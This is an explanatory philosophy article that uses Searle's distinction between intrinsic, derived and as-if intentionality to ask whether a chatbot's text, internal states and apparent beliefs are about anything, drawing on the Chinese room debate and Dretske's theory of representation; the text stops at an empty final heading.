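# Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality in AI systems

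## What are intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something or representing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a belief that the weather is rainy today, which is about the weather. Sentences also have this property. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", a row of ink marks that is about Napoleon because of its role in a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to communicate about him. An iceberg is not about anything, although a belief can be about an iceberg.

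Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to classify by their intentionality, or aboutness. A chatbot produces sentences that readers understand, and its users often say that it knows or believes something, or that it wants to help. The American philosopher John Searle developed a classification for such talk decades before these systems existed. A thing has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something regardless of what anyone else does with it or thinks of it. It has derived intentionality if it is about something only because of the intentionality of others, as a map is. As-if intentionality is a label for cases where people figuratively describe a thing as though it were about something, but it isn't.

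### Aboutness is not the same as intending

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against confusing "intentionality" with the everyday word "intention". It traces "intentionality" to the Latin *tendere* and likens the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Someone's memory of a childhood home is directed at that home, even if the person isn't planning anything. Intending to buy milk is an intentional state, but so are believing that the fridge is empty and hoping that the shop is open.

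In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined intentionality as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. On his view, beliefs, desires and intentions have this feature but undirected forms of anxiety and depression do not, so a state can be mental without being about anything.

The content of a belief or sentence is what it represents, and representing something differs from ordinary relations between things. A woman can sit next to Jones only if Jones exists, but she can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one, and people have believed in Poseidon. Representing something also depends on how it is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, to use an example of Dennett and Haugeland, then whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whether or not anyone knows it. But a man can hope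 that Jones will marry his sister without hoping, in the plain sense, that the Mad Strangler will. Aboutness therefore can't simply be a physical connection between a state and its object, since in Poseidon's case there is no object. Philosophers have not agreed on where aboutness comes from.

### Three sentences about thirst

The fullest statement of the three-way scheme comes from John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He starts from ascriptions, that is, statements that credit something with a meaning or a mental state, and asks what would make each of them true. His examples are:

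1. "I am now thirsty, really thirsty", from a speaker who has drunk nothing all day.
2. "My lawn is thirsty, really thirsty", from a speaker who has not watered it for a week.
3. "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty.'"

The speaker means the first sentence literally, and if it is true, it is true because the speaker consciously feels thirsty. Searle counts this feeling as intentional because it involves a desire to drink, so it is directed at something. He thinks a pain, by contrast, represents nothing beyond itself except its felt location in the body. Searle holds that humans and some other animals have intentional states as part of their biology, regardless of how anyone uses or describes them.

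The lawn sentence has nearly the same wording, including the emphatic "really", so neither grammar nor emphasis distinguishes the two. But the speaker means it as a figure of speech. Taken literally, it is false, because no state of the lawn is directed at water in the way that a desire is. The figure works because the lawn lacks water, and a person who lacked water would be thirsty. The dryness is a physical fact that a neighbour can learn from the remark and act on, even though the grass doesn't want anything.

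The ascription of meaning to the French sentence is literal again, although its subject is a string of words and not a person. It is true because French speakers can use those words to express a state of their own, and nobody has to be thirsty for it to be true. The same sequence of shapes might have meant something else, or nothing.

Searle compares this kind of dependence to an object's being a bathtub. The object would still have its mass if every observer died, but its being a bathtub depends on people who use it as one. It is still true that the object is a bathtub, and in much the same way it is true that the French sentence is about thirst.

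Derived intentionality is real, though discussions of the scheme often overlook this. Searle calls linguistic meaning "a real form of intentionality", and he puts correct maps of California and pictures of Winston Churchill in the same group. The word "derived" refers to the source of the aboutness and does not imply that there is less of it or that it is only apparent. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. Its entries can still be accurate or mistaken. So a critic who grants that a chatbot's text has derived intentionality has granted that the text means something.

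As-if intentionality is a figure of speech, though its name misleadingly suggests a third kind of intentionality alongside intrinsic and derived. Searle says explicitly that it "is not a kind of intentionality". Besides the lawn, he mentions a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature, a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture and a computer with a bigger "memory" than last year's. He does not object to this talk, and even expects some of it to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors die. He objects to drawing psychological conclusions from it, because the metaphors do not imply that any mental phenomenon is present.

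To call a chatbot's beliefs "as-if" is therefore to deny that it has beliefs. Anyone who wants to claim that it has simpler or fainter beliefs than a person's needs a different term.

### Where the words come from

Medieval Scholastic philosophers coined the term "intentionality", and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century. Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality, or aboutness, and that nothing physical does. Books seem to be a counterexample, because their sentences are about things but books have no minds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* gives the natural reply that a book's sentences lack what some philosophers call "original" intentionality, and are about things only because a writer and readers interpret them. The distinction between original and derived intentionality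 therefore appeals to anyone who wants to keep a special link between intentionality and minds.

Searle's preferred word, "intrinsic", came out of a dispute about computers. His 1980 article used a thought experiment, the Chinese room, to argue that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. He also dismissed remarks such as "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature" as metaphors, which he thought people find natural because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with critics' comments, and Searle titled his reply to them "Intrinsic Intentionality". In 1992 he cited that reply for the terminology, saying he had been using it for over a decade. In a note to *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he referred readers to three of his earlier writings, "especially" *Intentionality and its place in nature* (1984),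 a short paper in the journal *Synthese*.

Searle also widened the scheme. His 1980 definition mentions only mental states, so it would exclude sentences if read strictly. By 1992 he counted the meaning of a sentence as genuine intentionality, though derived.

Other authors mostly speak of "original" intentionality and contrast it with "derived" or "derivative" intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland use "original" and "intrinsic" interchangeably, and they describe the distinction as familiar and intuitive but recommend that philosophers give it up. Almost twenty years later, *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to Dennett, uses "original (or underived)" for the same idea. "Original" suggests that a thing does not get its aboutness from something else, while "intrinsic" suggests that the aboutness does not depend on an observer. Van Moer complains that many philosophers confuse the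 two and that the literature has no strict definition of "intrinsic". Searle stipulated that by "intrinsic" he meant real intentionality, as opposed to both the mere appearance of it and derived forms such as sentences and pictures.

Another drawback of a vocabulary with only two terms is that it has no separate place for figures of speech. When Dennett and Haugeland set out the view they mean to attack, they describe the internal state of a coin-detecting vending machine first as "a textbook case of derived intentionality" and a little later as "just metaphor". On Searle's scheme it cannot be both, because a state with derived intentionality really does mean that a coin is present, thanks to the people who built and use the machine, while a state that has meaning only metaphorically means nothing at all.

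### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the workings of the standard design in a survey for philosophers. The model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far:

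P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, a language model might give the highest probability to "be" as the next token. To compute such probabilities, it first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through its layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from the other tokens, weighted by their relevance in that context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in information from "class". These changing patterns of numbers are the model's internal states. To produce a longer passage, the system adds a predicted token to the text, feeds the lengthened text back in, and repeats.

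The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, developers train it further on selected examples of prompts with suitable responses, then use people's rankings of responses to push it towards helpful, honest and harmless answers.

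People wrote most of what the model was trained on, they ranked its responses, and they read what it produces. If its text has derived intentionality, that intentionality could come from many people, but none of them had to compose or even think of the particular sentence on a user's screen. In an ordinary encyclopedia, by contrast, somebody wrote each entry.

A model's training does not by itself show that nothing about the model has intentionality. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that, because developers pretrain these models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all they do. The inference is flawed because posttraining optimises the model for other ends, and because the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of it. But their point does not establish that a model has beliefs or means anything by its words.

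### Three things to classify

Suppose a chatbot prints the words "I am thirsty". The output is English text, so the obvious comparison is with Searle's French sentence, which gets its meaning from the people who speak French. We need an argument to settle whether a string that a machine has just put together gets its meaning in the same way, or has any meaning at all.

A separate question is whether the model's internal states, the patterns of numerical activity while it processes the text, represent anything. Some of them might represent thirst or water. Or they might track only which words tend to occur together, or count as representing something only because a researcher interprets them that way. The user who understands the printed sentence never sees these numbers, so the user's understanding can't straightforwardly give them content.

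People also ascribe attitudes to the chatbot. An attitude is a belief, desire, intention or similar state directed at a content. If someone says that the chatbot wants a drink, we can compare it with the speaker who is really thirsty and the lawn that isn't. Few people would hesitate to group the chatbot with the lawn. They may hesitate more over the claim that it believes Paris is the capital of France, or that it is trying to finish a task.

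Millière and Buckner likewise give linguistic meaning, representation and attitudes a section each. The answers for the three need not match. A sign that reads "Wet paint" means something without believing anything about paint. A model's text could be meaningful in the same way even if saying that the model believes something were always as figurative as saying that a lawn is thirsty. An internal state might also represent a city without being a belief about it, because a belief has to play some part in what its owner infers and does.

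## How do you tell which category a statement belongs to?

Searle does not set out a procedure for sorting ascriptions, but his remarks supply one. He separates literal from figurative ascriptions, and he describes derived intentionality as the result of "somebody else's uses of or attitudes toward the thing". That gives us two questions to ask in order:

1. Is the ascription literally true?
2. If so, would it stay true if nobody used the thing or took any attitude to it?

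If the ascription is not literally true, but people make it because the comparison is apt, the intentionality is only as-if. The second question then doesn't arise, since there is no aboutness to trace to a source. If the ascription is literally true, the intentionality is intrinsic when the ascription would stay true without users, and derived when it wouldn't. This gives the same classifications as Searle's for the lawn, the French sentence and the thirsty speaker.

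A "no" to the first question does not always mean that the intentionality is as-if, because the speaker may have meant the statement literally and been wrong. Someone who says that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very hungry" is mistaken about French, and someone who says in earnest that the lawn wants water has also said something false.

To answer the second question, we imagine the thing exactly as it is, but without what people do with it or think of it. Who made it doesn't matter. A child exists because of her parents, but she gets thirsty regardless of what they think of her or what she thinks of herself. Whether anyone uses the thing today doesn't matter either. A letter in a language whose last speaker has died still means what it meant, because people once used the language.

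In everyday speech "intrinsic" is often the opposite of "relational", but Searle sets that sense aside. His example is the moon, which has its mass intrinsically in the everyday sense but is a satellite only relative to the earth. It would still be a satellite if no astronomer had ever lived. So a belief could get its content partly from the believer's environment and still count as intrinsic under this test.

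### One thermostat, three statements

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. At a certain curvature, it closes an electrical circuit and starts the furnace. Suppose the thermostat also has a dial showing the room temperature, and its owner has set the furnace to come on below 20 degrees.

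"The dial says 20 degrees" is literally true if the pointer stands at 20, because "says" is ordinary English for what an instrument shows. But the pointer's position would not mean 20 degrees if nobody had used dials this way. If the manufacturer had printed a Fahrenheit scale, the same position would have meant 68. The dial's reading therefore has derived intentionality. It is a real reading, and it can be wrong, for instance if someone has knocked the pointer loose.

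"It believes the room is cold" fails the first question, so the belief is as-if, unless believing something takes much less than people usually suppose. The thermostat's strip has cooled and bent, and the furnace is running. The comparison with a person is useful because someone who turned up the heating in the same circumstances would probably believe that the room was cold.

"It switches on below 20 degrees" only describes what the thermostat does at certain temperatures. It attributes no meaning or mental state to the device, so the test doesn't apply. Someone who applied the two questions mechanically would classify it as intrinsic intentionality, because it is literally true and would be true in an empty house. The same precaution applies to things that depend on users. Searle's bathtub, for example, has no derived intentionality because it isn't about anything.

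All three statements describe one device at one moment. It follows that "Does a thermostat have derived or as-if intentionality?" has no single answer. The categories sort ascriptions, and one object can be the subject of several ascriptions that belong in different places. Rivers, maps and programs can be treated in the same way:

| Object | Derived | As-if | No intentionality ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|
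| A river | (none) | "The river is seeking the sea." | "The river flows into the sea." |
| A map of California | "The map shows Sacramento north-east of San Francisco." | "The map thinks the old bridge is still there." | "The map is a metre wide." |
| An accounting program | "This entry means that Ms Lee owes 40 dollars." | "The program remembers who owes money." | "The program takes up two gigabytes of memory." |

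The river has no entry under "derived" because nobody in this example uses it as a sign of anything. Its "seeking" resembles Searle's example in which he drops a stone and says that it wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows the rule S = ½gt², where S is the distance fallen in time t and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The equation describes the fall correctly, but the stone doesn't consult it or want to get anywhere.

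If the old bridge has collapsed but the map still shows it, what the map shows is literally false. We describe the same error figuratively when we say that the map "thinks" the bridge is there.

A statement's category can change over time. In 1992 Searle counted a computer's "memory" as an as-if case, but the metaphor has since become a literal term, as he expected. An engineer who mentions two gigabytes of memory is talking literally about storage capacity. This change in English is not evidence that computers have begun to remember things as people do. Similarly, if "knows" or "believes" acquired a technical sense for chatbots, that would not be evidence that chatbots had beliefs in the older sense.

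### Why a thermometer can be derived and a thermostat as-if

Measuring devices also appear in recent work on language models, apparently in a different category. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce, because responsibility requires the ability to make commitments, which in turn requires intrinsic intentionality. His example of intrinsic intentionality is a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard". If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If a thermometer wrongly displays "22°C", however, it is malfunctioning but is not mistaken about anything, and Keshet classifies its intentionality as derived.

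Keshet and Searle put similar devices in different categories because they are classifying different statements. For Keshet, the characters "22°C" are about the temperature in the derived sense, because their meaning comes from the people who designed the display and read it. Searle's example is the statement that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature, which is an as-if case. Both categories can apply to one device, since a thermometer could display a temperature in the derived sense while "perceiving" it only in the as-if sense.

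Keshet formally defines only intrinsic and derived intentionality, which makes his verdict on language models harder to interpret. He concludes that their "apparent intentionality is derived rather than intrinsic". This description fits the text a model prints better than it fits the model's supposed beliefs, because if people ascribe those beliefs only figuratively, the model has no beliefs, derived or otherwise. When he replies to the objection that we can usefully treat a model as having beliefs, he switches to the language of "as if".

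Keshet also defines derived intentionality too broadly, as aboutness that outsiders attribute to a system. Attribution is not enough, because people must also use the thing as a sign. A gardener who calls the lawn thirsty does not give it any kind of thirst. But if the gardener and a neighbour agree that an unwatered lawn will signal that the gardener is away, the brown grass does mean that the gardener is away, because they have adopted it as a sign.

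### Natural signs

The two questions give an odd result for natural signs, the philosophical term for things that carry information without anyone having arranged it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of tree rings. If the fifth ring in a trunk is much wider than the others, this indicates that the tree grew fastest in its fifth year. If the tree stood in a dry region, the ring may also indicate unusually heavy rain that year. "Indicates" here is a technical term for a strong correlation between two states of affairs.

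"The wide ring means that the fifth year was wet" seems literally true, and it would stay true if nobody had ever cut down a tree and looked. By the two questions alone, the ring therefore has intrinsic intentionality, as people and some animals do, a conclusion few philosophers would accept.

One response is to bring interpreters into the definition of a natural sign. Clarke (1977), in *Natural Signs and Evidence*, describes the traditional conception, on which a natural sign has significance for an interpreter although no other agent produced it to communicate. Millikan, in *Natural Signs*, similarly treats natural information as an affordance, meaning an opportunity for the particular animal or species that would interpret it. She argues that this solves a problem for theories based on correlation alone. How strongly wide rings correlate with rain depends on which trees we count, and the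 correlation alone doesn't determine which trees to count, but an animal's way of life might. However, an animal that *would* interpret a sign need not have done so, so it isn't clear that her proposal changes the answer to the second question.

I think a better response is to deny that carrying information amounts to aboutness.

 

Beliefs and dial readings can be false, but tree rings can't. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, explains that mere indicators cannot misrepresent. Suppose a tree's fifth ring is wide because a storm felled the neighbouring trees and let in more light, and the year was dry. The ring doesn't misrepresent the rainfall, because it never indicated rain, and anyone who concluded that the year was wet drew a bad inference. We can say of a thermostat, "The dial says 20 degrees, but it's really 17," but we can't say "The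 ring means that the year was wet, but it was really dry" without taking back the first half.

Indication is also much less selective than belief. The same ring indicates heavy rain, vigorous growth and anything else that reliably goes with them, but a person can believe that a year was wet without believing anything about trees.

So before asking the test's first question, we need to check that the statement credits the thing with a content that could be false or, in the case of a desire, unfulfilled. Statements about natural signs do not do this, so they fall outside all three categories.

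### Dretske's three types of representational system

The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of representation starts from natural signs, such as tree rings. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defines a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with something else. A car's tachometer qualifies because its function is to indicate how fast the engine is turning. This function makes error possible. A tachometer that shows 1,000 revolutions per minute while the engine is doing 3,000 is failing to perform its function. A tree ring can't be in error in this way because it has no function to perform.

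Where a system gets its function can vary, and this is the basis of the classification in Dretske (1988), in *Explaining Behavior*. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises the three types as follows:

- Type I systems consist of symbols with no power of their own to represent anything, such as maps and codes.
- Type II systems consist of signs that are causally related to what they indicate, such as gauges. People give them their functions, as they do with symbols.
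- Type III systems are natural systems whose indicator functions are their own and do not come from people.

Searle's scheme classes both maps and gauges as having derived intentionality, and Dretske's shows how they differ. If someone sticks a red pin in a wall map to stand for a shop and the shop moves, the pin stays where it is until a person moves it. In a fuel gauge, the fuel itself affects the needle. People decided that the needle should show drivers how much fuel is left, but it falls as the tank empties because of how the gauge works.

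Lockery and Stich point out that the curvature of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, which is why an engineer wired the strip into the circuit. This correlation would continue in an abandoned house, but the strip's function of indicating temperature depends on people. So does the standard that function sets, by which a strip that has rusted stiff is getting the temperature wrong. An instrument is thus a natural sign that people have given a function. Tree rings on their own belong to none of the three types, though a climatologist who uses them to reconstruct past rainfall arguably gives them a function like a gauge's.

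Type III systems need a function that nobody assigned, and Dretske's main example of how one could arise is learning. Lockery and Stich describe the case of a rat in a cage with a light and a lever:

1. When the light goes on, some state inside the rat's brain indicates that it is on. At first this state has no effect on the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. Pressing it while the light is off brings nothing.
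3. Over repeated trials the brain state comes to cause lever-pressing. It does so because it indicates the light, since a state that went with something else would not have led to food so reliably.
4. The state has now acquired the function of indicating the light, and on Dretske's view it represents the light and counts as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

The experimenter arranged the rewards, but nobody decided that this brain state should stand for the light, and nobody needs to know that the state exists. If Dretske is right, "The rat's brain state represents the light as being on" is literally true and would stay true even if nobody interpreted the state. The statement would therefore describe intrinsic intentionality by the two-question test.

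Dretske's account is disputed. Lockery and Stich find that his sketch of learning fits the known neurobiology of conditioning quite well, and they think his notion of representation is useful for studying animals, but they conclude that it is a poor model of human intentionality. Searle has a different reason to resist the account. He holds that we understand unconscious intentional states only through their accessibility to consciousness, and Dretske's account of the rat does not mention consciousness. The two-question test can't decide between these views because it specifies what intrinsic intentionality must be independent of, but not what produces it.

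### Five statements about one chatbot exchange

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it prints "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Someone might go on to make any of these statements about the exchange:

1. "The model gave 'Canberra' a higher probability than 'Sydney'." Neither question applies. The statement reports the result of a calculation, much as "It switches on below 20 degrees" reports what a thermostat does.

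2. "The printed sentence means that Canberra is the capital of Australia." For anyone who accepts this as literally true, it turns on the second question. Those who think that the printed string has no meaning at all stop at the first question.

3. "A pattern of activity inside the model represents Canberra." We first have to rule out that the pattern merely indicates Canberra, as a tree ring indicates rain. If it could misrepresent something, the statement turns on the second question: would the pattern still represent the city if no researcher had ever interpreted it?

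4. "The chatbot told the user that Canberra is the capital." This turns on the first question, and the answer depends on what "told" means. A road sign tells drivers the speed limit, and in that sense the telling is literal and derived. A friend who tells you something also intends you to learn it, and it is disputed whether a chatbot has any such intention.

5. "The chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital." This turns on the first question too. If the statement is only a figure of speech, the belief is as-if and the matter is closed. If it is literally true, we still have to ask whether it would be true of a chatbot that nobody ever described as believing anything.

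## Why did Searle deny that computers have intrinsic intentionality?

Searle gave two arguments that a computer doesn't get intrinsic intentionality from its program. In the Chinese room argument of 1980, he granted that a computer manipulates symbols but denied that this gives the symbols any content. Around 1990 he went further and argued that a machine's electrical states are symbols only because people treat them as symbols.

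### The Chinese room

Searle directed his argument at programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a reader will answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, by drawing on stored information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

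To test strong AI, he imagined doing the computer's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols entirely by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with further English rules for handing back certain Chinese symbols in response to it.
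4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call his responses answers, and the English rules the program.
5. After a while his answers are so good that nobody outside can distinguish them from a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about English stories, and to an outsider both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese. He has everything a program could give a computer, so if running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese.

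The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the more general version that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. Few people dispute that minds have contents, and a programmer can specify a program without mentioning what its symbols stand for. The third premise therefore most needs support, which the Chinese room is supposed to provide.

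People outside the room can read the slips of paper, so any meaning the slips have could be derived. But for Searle, saying that the room understands Chinese is an as-if ascription, like saying that an automatic door "knows when to open". He allowed that understanding comes in degrees, since his own French was better than his German, but he thought a computer's understanding was "zero" rather than partial.

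### What the argument leaves open

Searle answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, because people are machines that think. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff. He denied only that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program. Brains also run programs under some description, he said, but that isn't why they think.

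Searle's own explanation was that brains have biological causal powers that produce intentionality, much as mammary glands produce milk. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk or a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The comparison with milk assumes that understanding comes from a particular chemistry. It might instead depend on how a system's parts affect one another, as Steven Pinker suggested when he located the brain's causal powers in its "patterns of interconnectivity". Searle didn't identify these powers. He treated it as trivially true that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he asserted that stones and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff. He left the question of which other substances could produce intentionality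 to empirical research.

So if the Chinese room argument succeeds, running a program isn't enough to give a chatbot intrinsic intentionality. To show that the chatbot has none at all, Searle also needs the premise that nothing else about it, such as its hardware or its connections with the world, provides intrinsic intentionality. In the two best-known replies to the argument, critics look for understanding in places that Searle may have overlooked.

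### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols referred to hamburgers.

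Critics object that a man who memorises the system still doesn't become identical with whatever understands Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland argued that the man would be implementing another mind, so his own ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. David Cole, who has defended a similar view, gives the example of someone asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, so if they express anyone's beliefs, those beliefs aren't Searle's. The same program might also answer in Korean, with different memories and a denial that it knows any Chinese, which would suggest two minds besides Searle's.

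Searle anticipated the suggestion that one man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, we might have to say that our stomachs understand, because we can also describe digestion as information processing.

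This exchange ends in a stalemate. Searle is right that fluent answers don't prove that the system understands. But he set out to show that no program could be enough for understanding, so he has to rule out understanding in anything the program brings about, including things other than the man. The man can vouch only that he himself doesn't understand Chinese, which is a different claim from saying that the system doesn't.

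Defenders of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room wouldn't understand anything. They propose to put the computer in a robot, with a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected with things in the world. Searle pointed out that they thereby concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms, but to him they are all just symbols, and he doesn't know where they come from or what they do.

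The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is insufficient, but thought Searle was wrong about the robot. Fodor argued that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, but this doesn't mean every causal link is wrong. The objection is good, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were right. It was also part of a wider dispute about meaning. Many philosophers of the time were turning to externalism, the view that content depends partly on causal and social relations outside the thinker, while Searle continued to connect meaning with consciousness.

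### Neural networks and water pipes

Schank's programs followed rules that people had written, whereas language models are neural networks whose designers don't write the rules by which they choose words. In 1980 Searle considered a similar case, a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker and could run many processes in parallel. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the brain, until a Chinese answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of the brain's activity and leaves out its power to cause intentional states.

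In the original room, Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese. Nobody can report on behalf of the pipes, so this version of his argument relies on the feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who thought that brains work like neural networks, warned against trusting such feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agreed with Searle about the room, but compared his argument to that of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The frequency of the waves he makes is far too low for them to be visible. Jack Copeland made a related point about the "Chinese gym", in which a crowd of people jointly carry out the simulation. He argued that even if none of them understands Chinese, it doesn't follow that the simulation as a whole doesn't.

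The Chinese room can be adapted to a language model, since each step of the model's calculation is ordinary arithmetic that a person could do on paper. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a person doing one operation a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. We have no experience of a process on that scale, which is a reason to distrust our intuition about whether it understands anything, but not a reason to believe that it does.

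### Are there any symbols in a computer?

The Chinese room argument assumes that a computer handles symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, published about ten years later, Searle no longer granted this. On the standard definition, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computer rewrites 0s and 1s according to instructions. Engineers assign these symbols to physical states, for instance 1 to four volts and 0 to seven, so nobody will find a 0 or a 1 by opening a computer. The symbols can be assigned to very different physical systems, and the philosopher Ned Block had even described a logic gate built from cats, mice and cheese. Searle argued that carburettors are different because we define them by a physical effect, which pigeons, for example, could not be arranged to produce. Computation has no such physical definition, so he concluded that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics".

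A computer using a common code stores the first letter of "Canberra" in eight circuits as the pattern 01000011, which is 67 in binary, and 67 stands for "C". If engineers had assigned the two digits to voltages the other way round, the same circuits would hold 10111100, or 188. A further convention, English spelling, makes the string of letters a name for the city. The symbols therefore depend on people both for being symbols and for what they mean. Only the second dependence is derived intentionality in the strict sense. Until people give it a meaning, a voltage that counts as a 1 is like Searle's bathtub, which depends on its users to be a bathtub but isn't about anything.

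Searle wrote that when he adds 2 and 2 himself, the computation is "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real", but when a pocket calculator does the sum, the computation depends on human interpretation. The blog New Savanna (2017), which quotes the passage, calls this a semantic quibble and says the real issue is whether circuits like a computer's could produce intelligence or consciousness.

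Searle's argument also applies to machines that play games. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing that the game existed. To that person, a string such as "N–QB7" needn't mean anything. On Searle's view, a chess computer is in the same position, since its circuits go through electrical changes that its users read as moves. The same is true of IBM's Watson, a computer that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, except that its users read the output as answers in English. Schank, whose programs had provoked the Chinese room argument, reached a similar conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying in 2015 that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

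### Does a chip's causal structure settle what it computes?

Searle took the observer argument so far as to write that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program.

Block, Haugeland and David Chalmers replied that a computer has to match a program's actual steps and also be set up so that different inputs *would have* led it to take different steps. If someone had typed "2 + 3" into the calculator instead of "2 + 2", it would have displayed 5. No keystroke would have made the wall's molecules respond as Wordstar does. The molecules match the program only after the fact, for one sequence of events that an observer has picked out.

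This reply answers the wall example, and Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation would probably do the same. But he thought this made no difference to his main point, because someone still has to assign a computational role to the physical states. In a conference paper on Searle, Preston therefore treats the claim that computation depends on an observer as separate from the claim that everything computes.

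A single logic gate shows how much each side is entitled to. Suppose a gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high:

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| low | low | low |

If high counts as 1, this is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low counts as 1, the same gate is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Searle is right that the physics doesn't determine which labelling is correct. But neither labelling makes it a gate that outputs 1 only when its inputs differ, and the pattern in the table was there before anyone labelled it. Similarly, people can choose to measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but their choice doesn't affect how warm the room is.

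It would be hard for Searle to reconcile his other examples with the claim that the pattern isn't computation until somebody interprets it. He treats it as a plain fact that hearts pump blood, yet physics has no special term for pumps either. White, in a paper from the same conference as Preston's, doubts that anyone can tell from a vocabulary alone whether it is observer-relative. White also quotes the philosopher Endicott's complaint that Searle has "an exasperating proliferation of meanings" for the word "intrinsic".

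The observer argument also supports Searle's conclusion less than he might hope, even if we accept all of it. If programs exist only relative to an observer, then a computer is in itself an electrical system with a complicated causal structure. The Chinese room argument is about programs, so it can't show that such a system lacks intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who hope to build thinking machines can try to get semantics from causality instead of syntax. Searle's case against actual computers then rests on his claim about causal powers, which he argued for least.

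### What changes with language models?

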